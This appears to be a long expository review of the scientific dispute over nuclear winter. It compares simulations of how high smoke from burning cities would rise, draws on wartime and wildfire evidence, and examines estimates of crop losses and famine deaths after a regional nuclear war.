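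Forest fires give the group some independent support. The National Academies cite estimates that the world's vegetation fires emit between 1.9 and 3.9 Tg of soot every year, about as much as either group expects from the war between India and Pakistan, yet no nuclear winter follows. Most of that smoke stays low and rain soon removes it, so a large mass of soot is not enough on its own to cause a nuclear winter. But the comparison cannot settle how high a burning city would send its smoke, because forest fires spread their soot over a whole year and most burn much less fiercely than central Hiroshima did.

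### The argument over the missing firestorm

In a 2019 comment on the study, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen argued that Reisner's group had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The mass fires of the Second World War suggest four conditions for a firestorm: a fuel load of at least 4 g/cm², half the buildings burning at once, a burning area of at least 1.3 km², and wind slower than 3.6 metres per second. The fuel threshold is an estimate of the load at Hiroshima, which is thought to be the lowest at which anyone has seen a firestorm, so a lower load may be enough.

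Hess reports Robock's calculation that the simulated Atlanta suburb had 0.91 g/cm² of fuel across the whole square and only 0.14 g/cm² in the 13 km² target area. Toon's group had estimated 12.6 to 94.5 g/cm² for the top fifty targets in each country. Robock and his co-authors also objected that the simulation assumed strong surface winds and dry air and stopped after 40 minutes.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues agreed that the fires they simulated in 2018 had not formed a firestorm. They answered the objection about wind by noting that their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the limit. To answer the objection about fuel, they ran two more simulations, one with fuel at the firestorm threshold and one with fuel near the top of Toon's range. The soot figures below are for a hundred fires and are still based on the assumption that all burned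 fuel becomes soot.

| Fuel load | Soot produced | Soot above 12 km | Share above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 g/cm² (2018 study) | 3.7 Tg | 0.20–0.24 Tg | about 6% |
| 4 g/cm² | 8.5 Tg | 0.46 Tg | about 5% |
| 72 g/cm² | 23.8 Tg | 1.5 Tg | about 6% |

The run with 72 g/cm² did produce a firestorm, with air moving inwards and upwards at nearly 180 metres per second. By the same rough arithmetic, it gave off about 140 kilowatts per square metre, a little less than Toon's estimate for Hiroshima. Yet the share of soot above 12 km hardly changed. This is the Los Alamos group's best evidence, because the fire was about the right strength and so answers the objection that the suburb was too thinly built. The group thinks the 1.5 Tg should be divided by 10 to 100, which would leave between 0.015 and 0.15 Tg.

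The result also suggests that both sides may have put too much weight on whether a fire counts as a firestorm. Toon's group has since argued that a fire with a moving front could burn about as much fuel as a firestorm and send its smoke about as high.

If Toon is right about the fuel and Los Alamos is right about the plume, the outcome would be much milder than in the standard 5 Tg runs. If about 22% of the 6.6 Tg of soot stayed aloft, as in the 2018 climate run, the stratosphere would receive roughly 1.5 Tg. That is near the bottom of the 1 to 5 Tg range that Robock and colleagues gave in 2007, and would mean a cooling of about 0.4°C.

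### Objections that the reply leaves open

The new runs also have a weakness. When the fuel load rose from 1 to 72 g/cm², soot increased only about sixfold, so the fraction of the fuel that burned fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. Reisner's group explains that a very dense fire uses up its oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in. That is reasonable for the first 40 minutes, but in a real city the remaining fuel could go on burning for hours as air reached it.

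Reisner and colleagues reply that the first half-hour is decisive. In their simulations, thin materials such as paper burn first and fast. Their heat makes the air above more stable, so later smoke rises less easily, and slower-burning furniture and timber put less soot into the upper atmosphere.

The wartime record fits this poorly. In Hamburg the fires were widespread within 30 minutes but burned most fiercely two to three hours after the bombing, and they lasted five to six hours. The fires at Hiroshima also peaked hours after the explosion, so the delay in Hamburg is not explained simply by incendiary bombs lighting a city more gradually than a nuclear flash does. Brown, Koo and Reisner also noted in 2023 that buildings hold in heat, so a city fire may burn more of its thick fuel than a forest fire does, but the objection about duration still stands.

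Another objection is that the group left moisture out of all the simulations. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases latent heat, which pushes the smoke higher. The *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* agrees that this needs more research, but adds that a moist plume also makes rain, which might remove more than the 20% of the soot that Mills and colleagues assumed. Either effect could be larger, so leaving out moisture doesn't show that the 6% is too low. But the group has not calculated the share for an ordinary humid day.

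Their other main argument is that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, judging from satellite images, and that concrete buildings burn poorly and collapse into rubble that smothers the fire. But the contents of those buildings do burn. Surveys collected by the National Academies found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in 35 residential buildings and 19 kg in eight office buildings in Kanpur, India, nearly nine-tenths of it in movable things such as furniture and paper. If three-storey residential buildings like these covered half the ground, the area would average about 4.5 g/cm² of fuel, just over the firestorm threshold.

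The effect of rubble is harder to judge. Concrete-block walls fail under much less pressure than wooden houses do, but reinforced concrete withstands more. According to the National Academies, rubble may reduce the early fires by up to 30 or 40% in some cases, and nobody knows how it affects later fires. Concrete therefore makes a firestorm less likely in South Asia than it was in Hiroshima, with its wooden buildings, but doesn't rule one out.

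Los Alamos has a stronger case against the assumption that every bomb would start a mass fire. Most climate studies assume this, but the National Academies call it unlikely. Of the two cities attacked with atomic bombs, only Hiroshima had a firestorm. The National Academies estimate that Nagasaki's burned area was about a quarter of Hiroshima's, and list firebreaks, less fuel, and hills that shielded buildings from the flash as possible reasons.

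### How well tested the fire model is

HIGRAD-FIRETEC simulates how a fire and the surrounding air affect each other, which earlier studies of the India–Pakistan war did not do. However, its developers built it for wildfires and have checked it mainly against deliberate forest burns. *A High Flux Forest Fire Scenario for Assessing Relative Model Accuracy* (Brown, Mendoza et al., 2019), which Koo and Reisner co-wrote, states that the model's treatment of burning had "not been sufficiently tested for urban fire scenarios" or for ignition by unusually intense heat.

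That paper compared HIGRAD-FIRETEC with a Sandia program tuned to an experiment in which concentrated sunlight set fire to a pine. Both programs simulated 36 trees under the same burst of heat. In a light wind their results agreed well, with about 500 kg burned after a minute. In stronger winds more burned in HIGRAD-FIRETEC and less in the Sandia program, possibly because of a known fault in the Sandia program, according to the paper. The comparison gives mild support to the way HIGRAD-FIRETEC models the ignition of trees, but it is far from a test of the model on a burning city.

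In November 2019 Reisner told a seminar at NCAR that the group was adding soot chemistry and latent heat to the program, and testing whether modern building materials burn. *New research on megafire smoke plumes clarifies what they contain* (University of Maryland, Baltimore County, 2023) reports that Los Alamos scientists later spent three years burning trees and other objects under controlled conditions to measure the carbon in their smoke. Stephen Guimond of that university worked with them to simulate smoke from very large wildfires. They concluded that earlier studies had misjudged how much of the smoke was soot and how it rose, because their grids were too coarse to represent the plumes. This is some reason for caution about the forest-fire evidence for self-lofting, but it does not contradict the claim that sunlight lifts dark smoke.

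Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Blazing partnerships* (2024) describes a newer source of data, a firefighters' training school in New Mexico. Drones collect smoke particles from fires in mock rooms and buildings, and Reisner's team studies how the number and size of openings affect the burning. Reisner said, "I wish we knew about this facility probably 20 or 30 years ago." Before using the school, the team had relied partly on small test fires that resembled wildfires more than burning buildings.

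### Wars with larger warheads

The 2018 study and the 2019 reply cover only 15-kiloton weapons. Toon's scenario of a war between the United States and Russia uses 100-kiloton warheads, and there are several reasons not to apply the Los Alamos result directly to it.

Toon's group expects a fire more than about 10 km wide to drive smoke deep into the lower stratosphere, and a smaller one to send it only to the middle or upper troposphere. Toon's figures for burned area imply a fire about 4 km wide for a 15-kiloton bomb, which is below that threshold, and about 10.5 km wide for a 100-kiloton bomb, which is just above it.

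Rubble should also matter less at higher yields. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so going from 15 to 100 kilotons makes the wrecked area about 3.5 times as large. The burned area in Toon's scenario becomes 6.7 times as large, so a larger share of the fire is among buildings that are still standing.

However, Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago produced no firestorm. The lack of a firestorm is weak evidence about smoke without figures for how much there was and how high it rose, especially since firestorms and other mass fires may lift soot about equally well.

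The number of weapons also matters. If about 22% of the 180 Tg of soot in Toon's large war stayed aloft, the stratosphere would receive around 40 Tg, more than the 16 to 36 Tg that cooled the surface by 2 to 5°C in the expanded India–Pakistan scenario. Such a war would avoid a severe winter only if much less fuel burned than Toon assumes, or if much less of the smoke rose than in the 2018 run. Reisner does not rule out a climatic effect from a bigger attack, and has estimated that it would take strikes on at least 50 to 100 cities within a region.

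## What decides it: how much burns and how high the smoke rises

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory got both global cooling and no global effect from the same pair of models. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated a hundred-weapon war between India and Pakistan and varied how much fuel the fires burned. When each fire burned 1 g/cm², the soot soon dropped out of the lower atmosphere and the global climate did not change. When each burned 16 g/cm² and all hundred burned at the same time, soot reached the stratosphere, dimmed the sun and cooled the surface.

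If they are right, Toon's group and Los Alamos have each described a fire that could happen. The outcome of a real war would then depend on how much of each city burned, how fast it burned and how humid the air was. Researchers have poor data on all three.

### The Livermore result

Wagman's group first simulated single plumes of smoke in a weather model, then released the soot in a global climate model at the heights the plumes had reached. Each fire filled a circle 2 km in radius, about the area that burned at Hiroshima. The fires gave off between 10 and 160 kilowatts per square metre. The two fuel loads, 1 g/cm² and 16 g/cm², also differ by a factor of 16, so they presumably correspond to those two extremes. According to the National Academies, the weaker fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up. Stronger fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere and had a larger effect on climate.

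ZME Science reports that fires in dense districts could cool the Earth three times as much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. Wagman's group considers the size of the cooling very uncertain because it depends on what the smoke is made of and how the model represents the particles.

The dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate. The National Academies note that in many regions air passes through the stratosphere faster in NCAR's model than measurements suggest, so that model should, if anything, clear soot too early. But Coupe and colleagues found that soot falls out sooner when its particles can clump together, which the earlier simulations did not allow.

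The weapons laboratories usually doubt severe effects, but this study, partly funded by the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, found that a small nuclear war could cool the planet if enough fuel burned.

### How much fuel a city holds, and how much of it burns

An average American city is much closer to Livermore's low case than to its high one. The National Academies cite a 1991 inventory that counted building materials and contents and averaged them over an area that included the open ground between buildings. Residential areas held about 1.3 g/cm², commercial areas 2.4 and industrial areas 4.4, and whole cities averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. According to the older study of innermost districts that Toon's group cites, city centres can hold ten or twenty times as much. A warhead aimed at a suburban airfield could therefore produce a fire like Livermore's low case, while one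 aimed at a downtown could produce a fire like its high case.

Toon's group assumes 11 tonnes of fuel per person everywhere, but a 2021 study of Washington, D.C., cited by the National Academies, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes depending on land use. A single figure will tend to underestimate the fuel in office districts, where few people live, even if the total for the whole city is about right.

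Asian surveys measure fuel per square metre of floor, so the fuel per square metre of ground depends on the number of storeys. Homes in the Chinese province of Zhejiang averaged 25 kg per square metre of floor. If ten-storey blocks with that much fuel covered 30% of the ground, the district would hold 7.5 g/cm², nearly twice the usual threshold for a firestorm. With the same fuel and coverage, reaching 16 g/cm² would take blocks of about 21 storeys. Modern high-rise districts can therefore hold enough fuel for a very large fire, but 16 g/cm² across a hundred target areas is a demanding assumption.

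The Livermore figures are also for fuel that burns, and much of a city's fuel might not burn. The densest Los Alamos run had 72 g/cm² of fuel, and a hundred fires consumed 23.8 Tg over 1,300 km². That is about 1.8 g/cm², or a fortieth of the fuel present. So that run started with more than four times as much fuel as Livermore's high case but burned about a ninth as much.

Most of that gap comes from how long the fires burned. The Los Alamos run covered 40 minutes, while Livermore's fires lasted about four hours, judging by its fuel loads and heat figures. While burning, the two fires released heat at similar rates, roughly 140 and 160 kilowatts per square metre. Yet only about 6% of the soot in the Los Alamos run rose above 12 km, while the smoke in Livermore's simulations gathered at around 15 km. Humidity can explain that difference in height because Los Alamos simulated dry air, while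 the fires' intensity was too similar to explain it.

### Why a dry plume stops rising

In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, atmospheric scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how hot a dry plume would have to be to reach the stratosphere.

Rising air expands as the pressure around it falls, and the expansion cools it by about 10°C per kilometre. The surrounding air also gets colder with height, but only by about 6°C per kilometre in their example. A plume that starts out warmer than its surroundings therefore loses about 4°C of that difference with every kilometre it climbs, and it stops rising when it is no longer warmer than the air around it.

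Tarshish and Romps start the calculation 1 km above the ground, near the top of the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind. In the tropics the stratosphere begins at about 15 km, so the plume must climb 14 km to reach it. To do that, it must start roughly 14 km × 4°C per km = 56°C warmer than the air around it, which they round to 60°C.

A real plume needs more than that, because it draws in cool air as it rises. With this mixing included, the calculation becomes

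D = 4L × (e^(14/L) − 1)

D is how much warmer than the surrounding air the plume must be at 1 km, in degrees Celsius. L is the mixing length in kilometres, or how far a plume rises before outside air substantially dilutes it. Tarshish and Romps set it at about five times the radius of the fire. A fire 10 km in radius therefore has a mixing length of 50 km, and its plume must be about 65°C warmer, hardly more than without mixing. The formula gives about 120°C for a fire the size of Hiroshima's, 2 km in radius, and about 300°C for a fire 1 km in radius. The stratosphere begins lower near the poles, so a plume there needs only about 40°C without mixing and about twice that with strong mixing.

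They then simulated how hot the plumes from large fires get. Fires giving off 50 kilowatts per square metre produced plumes that were at most about 25°C warmer than their surroundings at 1 km. Widening the fire did not make its plume warmer. A wider plume mixes less with the surrounding air as it rises, but the winds blowing in along the ground also carry heat away from a wide fire more effectively, so its air starts out less hot.

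More intense burning helps the plume only modestly, because the temperature advantage grows with the two-thirds power of the heat. For the widest fire they considered, doubling the heat from 50 to 100 kilowatts raised the advantage from about 20°C to 32°C, which is half of what the plume needs. By the same rule, even the 170 kilowatts that Toon's group estimates for Hiroshima would raise it to only about 45°C. The simulated temperatures are uncertain by about 10°C, too little to make up the difference.

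In 1988, Small and Heikes simulated a dry plume that reached the stratosphere. In all the other simulations that Tarshish and Romps reviewed, dry plumes stopped short of it. Tarshish and Romps suspected that the error came from simulating only two dimensions, but their own two-dimensional runs did not reproduce Small and Heikes's result, and they could not explain it.

### What condensing water adds

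Latent heat slows the cooling of humid air as it rises, so a moist plume stays warmer than the air around it. Ordinary thunderstorms reach the top of the troposphere this way, even though the initial temperature difference between their air and its surroundings is only a tenth or a hundredth of what a city fire would produce. A fire plume in humid air should therefore easily rise as high.

Tarshish and Romps tested this by recreating the conditions of the 2018 Los Alamos study, with the stratosphere beginning at 12 km. In dry air the smoke settled at about 5 km, broadly as Los Alamos had found. At 70% relative humidity it rose to 12 km. They repeated the run at ten humidities from 0 to 90%. Above 50% the smoke reached the bottom of the stratosphere or went higher, and at about 40% it stopped in the middle of the troposphere. It behaved much as it had in dry air only when the humidity was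 20% or less.

Wagman's group had found something similar. When they switched off the heat from condensation, their smoke settled at 8 km instead of 15 km.

| Simulated fire | Heat given off (kW/m²) | Air | Where the smoke went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, about 1 g/cm² of fuel present | about 22 | dry | mostly below 9 km |
| Los Alamos, 72 g/cm² present | about 140 | dry | about 6% above 12 km |
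| Berkeley | 40 | dry | about 5 km |
| Berkeley | 40 | 70% humidity | 12 km |
| Livermore, 1 g/cm² burned | 10 | humid | 2–4 km |
| Livermore, 16 g/cm² burned | 160 | humid | about 15 km |

This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos estimate. The 6% figure may well be right for a dry day, and it held up when the group simulated a much fiercer fire, but it is weak evidence about a humid day. Much of South Asia is very humid during the summer monsoon and fairly dry for part of the winter, so the same war might have quite different effects in July and January.

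Humid air alone isn't enough to carry smoke high, since Livermore's weak fires also burned in humid air and their smoke stayed low. The Berkeley fire had about the same amount of fuel, 0.91 g/cm², but Tarshish and Romps assumed that most of it burned within an hour or so. That gives 40 kilowatts per square metre, while burning the same fuel over four hours gives about 10. They had to estimate the heat because Los Alamos hadn't kept exact figures, and their estimate is nearly twice what the fuel burned in the Los Alamos run implies. Their humid run therefore doesn't prove that smoke from that suburb would have reached the stratosphere.

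Work on wildfires also points to a threshold. In *How Sensible Heat Release and Water Vapor Emissions from Fires*, Müller, Senf and Tegen (2026) simulated extreme forest fires and found that tall storm clouds formed abruptly once the fire's heat passed 50 kilowatts per square metre. Below that, the smoke stayed fairly low. The exact threshold must vary with the weather, but such an abrupt change would explain how two competent groups could get opposite answers from fires that differ only moderately.

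### Rain takes some of the soot back out

The clouds that lift smoke also remove some of it. Droplets form around soot particles, and falling rain sweeps up others. Tarshish and Romps did not simulate this removal. They represented soot with a marker that moved with the air and could not wash out, so they calculated how high the smoky air would rise but not how much soot would still be in it. They acknowledge that rain could remove much of the soot, as Penner and colleagues suggested in 1986. But soot could also change the droplets in a way that makes the cloud grow more vigorously and carry smoke higher.

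Toon's group assumes that rain removes a fifth of the soot. Black rain fell on Hiroshima after the bombing, so some soot washed out there, but that isn't enough to work out how much stayed in the air.

As a rough calculation, suppose humid air raised the share of soot that the plume lifts into the stratosphere from 6% to 60%. Rain would have to remove nine-tenths of that soot to bring the share back to 6%. If rain removed half, the stratosphere would still get five times as much as in the dry case. So Los Alamos is right that moisture brings rain as well as lift, but its estimate holds only if the rain removes soot extremely efficiently.

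### What the wartime fires show

The best new evidence on Hiroshima comes from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. Starr (2026) reports in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* that the navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 km away and 7.4 km up. According to a military memorandum, the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze, not the curve of the Earth. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon then, and a team led by Romps used this to calculate how tall it must have been.

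Air bends light slightly downwards, which lets people see a little past the horizon. Without this bending, the cloud would have had to be nearly 16 km tall. Romps's team reconstructed that day's temperatures and pressures from three weather records and ran the calculation 100,000 times to allow for errors in the plane's position and height. They concluded with 95% confidence that the cloud reached at least 11.3 km.

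That is in the upper troposphere, about where the climate modellers release their soot. It is still below the stratosphere, so sunlight would have had to lift the soot the rest of the way. The figure is also the height of the cloud's top and doesn't measure how much soot was up there.

Another reason for caution is that the crew may have been watching what was left of the bomb's own cloud. In nuclear tests, clouds from bombs of this size rose to between 10 and 13 km without heat from a burning city, and the log entry dates from about 9:50 a.m. in Hiroshima, an hour before the fires entered their most violent phase. If the crew were watching smoke from the fires, it may have climbed higher later in the day.

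A well-known photograph of Hiroshima shows smoke from the burning city, though people often mistake it for the mushroom cloud. *The clouds of Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2026) explains that it was taken from a reconnaissance plane several hours after the explosion, when the wind had already carried the mushroom cloud away. The photograph shows that the fire built a tall cloud of its own, but estimates of that cloud's height from photographs have been uncertain.

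Researchers also disagree about how strong the Hiroshima fire was. Toon's group puts it at about 170 kilowatts per square metre over 13 km². Tarshish and Romps cite a 2011 reconstruction with 20 kilowatts per square metre and a radius of 1 km, for a total heat output about 35 times smaller. A dry plume from a fire that weak would stop rising below 5 km. If the weak estimate is right and smoke from the fire really did reach 11 km, condensing water must have provided most of the lift, and many modern city fires could send smoke just as high. If the strong estimate is right, Hiroshima is evidence only of what very intense fires can do.

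The National Academies estimate that the Hamburg plume reached 9 to 12 km, but the amount of fuel is also in doubt here. Redfern and colleagues (2020) note in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* that Penner and colleagues used about 2.6 g/cm² when they simulated the fire. The survey that Toon's group relies on found 16 g/cm² in part of the burned area. The Hamburg plume could therefore be evidence that a moderate amount of fuel is enough to lift smoke that high, or that it takes a great deal.

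Dresden also had a firestorm, but observations of smoke height from wartime fires are sparse, and nobody measured how much soot any of these cities sent up. The wartime record supports the claim that a burning city can send smoke to about 10 km. We can't estimate from it how often a nuclear explosion would start such a fire, because there have been only two nuclear attacks and Nagasaki had no firestorm.

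### What wildfire smoke shows

Scientists have measurements from wildfires that they lack from the war. The hottest wildfires create their own thunderstorms, called pyrocumulonimbus clouds, which can carry smoke into the stratosphere. NASA's *Chasing Fire Clouds in Utah* (2026) reports that about 70 of these storms form worldwide each year and that their smoke may supply up to a quarter of the soot and organic particles in the lower stratosphere.

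The Canadian smoke of August 2017 contained only about a hundredth of a teragram of soot, but instruments around the world tracked it for more than eight months, according to *Towering wildfire clouds are affecting the stratosphere and the climate, demonstrates study* (2023). Aircraft that flew through the smoke found soot particles with an extremely thick coating, which seems to condense on them as the plume rises and cools. Such coatings usually make soot absorb more sunlight, and they help water condense on the particles. City soot might pick up a similar coating, but nobody has sampled it to find out.

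The Australian fires around New Year 2020 sent smoke higher, up to 16 km according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*. Sunlight then heated the smoke, which made it rise further. The National Academies cite several sets of observations in which it climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March. Müller and colleagues compare the quantity of smoke with the output of a major volcanic eruption, though soot is only a small part of wildfire smoke.

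Until recently, weather models put the Australian smoke much too low. Researchers at KIT explained the error in a series of studies from 2025 and 2026. They used satellite measurements of the fire's heat to warm the air in their model, which raised the plume more than any other factor. Water vapour from the burning vegetation also helped it rise, and sunlight then lifted the smoke further. A coarse grid spread the heat from the hottest parts of the fire over too large an area, so the plume stayed too low unless the researchers increased the heat to compensate.

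KIT's ranking is compatible with the Berkeley finding that moisture is essential, because KIT measured the effect of adding vapour from the fire to air that already contained moisture. Heat from the fire starts the storm cloud, and condensation inside the cloud then carries the smoke up.

A separate model, which Livermore helped to fund, supports this reading. The Department of Energy's *Modeling Storm Clouds Caused by Extreme Wildfires* (2026) reports that the model reproduced the timing, height and strength of the clouds over California's 2020 Creek Fire. The researchers combined satellite data on the fire, a model of the rising plume and a method for lifting moist air from near the ground. When they removed or simplified any of these, the simulated storm weakened badly or never formed.

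The wildfires show that fires can put smoke into the lower stratosphere, that some soot remains after passing through the cloud, and that sunlight lifts it further. They are much weaker evidence of how much soot a nuclear war would put there. The Canadian soot was a tiny fraction of the 5 Tg in the standard nuclear war simulations, and it came from fires that scientists studied because they were extreme. Only a small fraction of wildfires produce these storms, so Los Alamos is right to call them exceptional. NASA lists why so few do as an open question.

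A burning city differs from a burning forest in ways that should mostly help its smoke rise. City centres can hold ten times as much fuel per square metre as dense forest. A nuclear explosion also lights a whole area at once, whereas a wildfire usually burns along its edge. A compact fire sends smoke higher than a long, thin one of the same area because its plume draws in less outside air. City smoke should also contain a larger share of soot, so sunlight would warm it more. No one yet knows whether rain would remove a larger share of city smoke than of forest smoke.

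### Measurements that would separate the positions

Better fuel maps are the easiest to get, and they are already appearing. Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Robock and Toon, have mapped the burnable mass of buildings, their contents, cars, petrol stations and refineries across the mainland United States in 250-metre squares. Anyone can now overlay a list of targets and see how much fuel lies within each burned area. If most targets had less than about 2 g/cm² of fuel, the Los Alamos conclusion would probably hold for them in humid air too, unless the fuel burned very quickly. If many had 10 g/cm² or more, a shortage of fuel would no longer be a good reason to expect a mild outcome.

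No map of that kind yet covers India or Pakistan, whose cities the two sides have argued about most. Toon thinks satellite measurements of the type and volume of buildings could fill the gap worldwide, according to the summary of the October lecture at CISAC. The Future of Life Institute's *WUDAPT-based framework for numerical simulations of nuclear urban fires and pyroconvective plumes* describes a project that would use data on the shape of cities to simulate groups of burning cities anywhere in the world, including the heat, the smoke and how high the smoke rises.

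Researchers also need to find out how much of the fuel shown on maps would burn, and how fast. Test fires in furnished rooms and collapsed buildings could show whether most of the fuel burns in the first hour, as Los Alamos expects, or keeps the fire hot for several hours, as at Hamburg. The same fires could supply missing data on how much soot each kilogram of a building's contents gives off when air is short, how large the soot particles are and whether they are coated. A soot yield close to the 2% that Toon's group assumes would leave the published soot totals about the same, while a yield of 0.5% would cut them to a quarter, however high the smoke rises.

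Rainout is the hardest to measure because it happens inside violent clouds. Scientists can measure the ratio of soot to carbon monoxide near a fire and again at the top of the cloud, much as they did with the Canadian smoke sampled over Florida. In August 2026, a research aircraft on a NASA mission flew through smoke from a Utah wildfire at about 12 km, within a day after the fire's storm clouds formed. Flights like this can settle the question for forest fires. The nearest substitute for a city fire would be a wildfire that burned into a large town and set off its own storm, with an aircraft close enough to sample the smoke before it spread.

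## From cooling to crop failure and deaths

If the soot reaches the stratosphere and the climate models are right about the resulting cooling, the death toll depends on how far harvests fall and who gets the remaining food. Researchers can estimate the fall in harvests fairly well, at least for small wars. Who gets the food depends mostly on politics, and can change the death toll by billions.

### How a cooler, darker summer reduces a harvest

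A crop model is a computer program that simulates a field day by day. It uses each day's temperature, sunlight and rain to calculate how much the plants grow, how much water they use and how close they are to ripening. Researchers run the program for thousands of patches of farmland and add up the yields.

Ripening depends mostly on warmth. Agronomists measure this warmth in growing degree-days, which add up the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds a minimum, about 10°C for maize. Where the growing season averages 20°C, a maize variety that needs 1,300 degree-days gains 10 a day and ripens in 130 days. If the season is 2°C cooler, it gains only 8 a day and needs about 163 days. If the first hard frost comes after 150 days, the grain never ripens, so a small drop in temperature can destroy the whole crop. Dimmer light also slows photosynthesis, and drier soil limits growth.

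Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, ran six crop models for the 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan. They took the changes in weather from NCAR's climate model, in which the land cooled by 1.8°C on average over the first five years and rainfall fell by 8%. They simulated each post-war year 29 times, applying those changes to the real daily weather of each year from 1981 to 2009, so that the results would include the usual variation between good and bad seasons. They left out India and Pakistan, whose farms would suffer from the war itself.

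Simulated calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by 11% on average over five years, and by 12.4% in the worst year, the fourth. The largest actual drop since records began in 1961 was 4.6%, in 2012. Soybeans fell by 17%, maize by 13%, wheat by 11% and rice by only 3%. Most rice grows within 30 degrees of the equator, where the cooling is milder and does less harm. Losses were much heavier farther north, with maize production falling by 17.5% in the United States and Canada and by 48% in Russia.

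Jägermeyr and colleagues changed one weather variable at a time to find out how much each reduced maize production. Lower temperatures alone cut production by 5.0%, weaker sunlight by 3.7%, less rain by 2.5%, and a drop in the heat that the sky radiates downwards by 0.9%. These losses add up to 12.1%, the same as when all four variables changed together. Cold was the largest single cause, but it accounted for less than half of the loss.

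The six models give very similar results for maize and soybeans, but their estimates of the worst-year loss for wheat range from 3% to 30%. The wheat estimates differ partly because winter wheat needs a spell of cold to develop properly, and the models simulate this differently.

The crop models may also share a bias. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) expects them to understate the harm from sudden cold, because scientists built them to study global warming. It is adding damage from cold, waterlogging and floods to three of them. Jehn (2026) writes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to the UN's scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, that nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Experiments in growth chambers are under way. The missing calibration should matter little in the 5 Tg scenario, where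 sunlight fell by only about 5%, but it is a serious gap in estimates for a war between the United States and Russia.

If the crop losses in these results shrink in proportion to the soot, the roughly 0.8 Tg that seems to have stayed aloft in the 2018 Los Alamos run would reduce the world's calories from these four crops by a little under 2%, which is less than the normal year-to-year variation of about 2.6%. Farmers and traders might notice several slightly poor years in a row, but climate alone would not cause a worldwide famine.

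### Why the shortage arrives late

Grain stocks delay the effect of a bad harvest. Jägermeyr and colleagues fed their projected crop losses into a model of the maize and wheat trade. In that model, countries first draw on their stocks, then adjust their imports and exports, and finally cut their own use. World stocks of the two grains fell from about 20% of a year's use to 11% after one year and 0.4% after four.

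Use of maize and wheat fell by only 1.2% in the first year but by 13% in the fourth. By then, 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion had lost more than a fifth of their supply. Countries that import most of their grain did worst, even where their own harvests had barely fallen. Somalia lost 92% of its wheat. The United States, Brazil and Argentina lost less than 3% of their maize and wheat because they kept grain they would otherwise have exported.

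The trade model exaggerates the hardship in one respect, because it treats each grain separately and so leaves out people replacing wheat with maize. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate deaths. They thought an estimate would require much more detail about incomes, local markets and nutrition.

### Where the billions of deaths come from

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These are the totals most people quote. The researchers simulated six amounts of soot, from 5 Tg in the original hundred-weapon scenario to 150 Tg in the 4,400-weapon one.

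Xia's team used a climate model, a crop model and a model of ocean fisheries. In their simulations, calories from the main crops fell over the first five years by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 50% with 47 Tg. With 150 Tg, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Wild sea fish could not make up the loss because they provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat. The team assumed that all other crops would decline as much as the four they had simulated, and that meat, milk and egg production would fall with the supply of feed.

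Next they assumed that all international food trade stops and that people use up all stored food in the first year. Each country then has to live on what it grows. For the second year, the team calculated how many people that food could support at 1,911 kilocalories a day, which is enough for an underweight person to go on working. Everyone else gets nothing and counts as a death. For a country with too little food, the sum is roughly

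people without food = population × (1 − kilocalories available per person ÷ 1,911)

A country of 60 million people with 1,274 kilocalories a day for each person can support two-thirds of them, so the method counts 20 million deaths. The world totals are the sum of these national figures. They estimate how many people the remaining food could not support under a particular set of rules, not how many would die.

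No government would hand out food this way, and the rule probably overestimates deaths in some countries and underestimates them in others. If the country in the example shared its food equally, everyone would get slightly more than the roughly 1,145 kilocalories a body uses at rest. People would lose weight and many would fall ill, but a large part of the 20 million might survive a bad year. In a country with only 900 kilocalories per person, equal shares would eventually kill nearly everybody, but under the rule almost half the population survives.

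### What the ban on trade does to the numbers

For the smallest war, the assumption about trade affects the death estimate more than the cold does. Xia's team also estimated that if trade stopped in a year with no war and no crop losses, about 5% of the world's people, or 350 million, would have no food. Their estimate for 5 Tg of soot is lower, at 255 million, because the team assumed people would also eat half of the grain that farmers now feed to animals.

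In that scenario, the United States would have 71% more food calories available than before the war and France 59% more, since both would keep the food they normally export and eat some of their animal feed. It is hard to believe that neither would sell or give away any of this food while hundreds of millions starved abroad. If people shared the world's food evenly, there would be enough for everyone at 5 Tg, even if none of the animal feed went to people. The figure of 255 million is therefore very weak evidence of how many people the climate effects of that war would kill.

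A world with enough food can still have a famine. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, although farmers grew far more food than everyone needed. After even a small nuclear war, poor countries would compete with rich ones for grain at much higher prices.

The figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from the most severe scenarios, in which 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each produce 37 Tg of soot, or 500 such weapons produce 47 Tg. SIPRI estimates that the two countries together have 360 warheads, well below 500. With 250 weapons of 15 kilotons each, the same method gives 16 Tg of soot and 926 million people without food.

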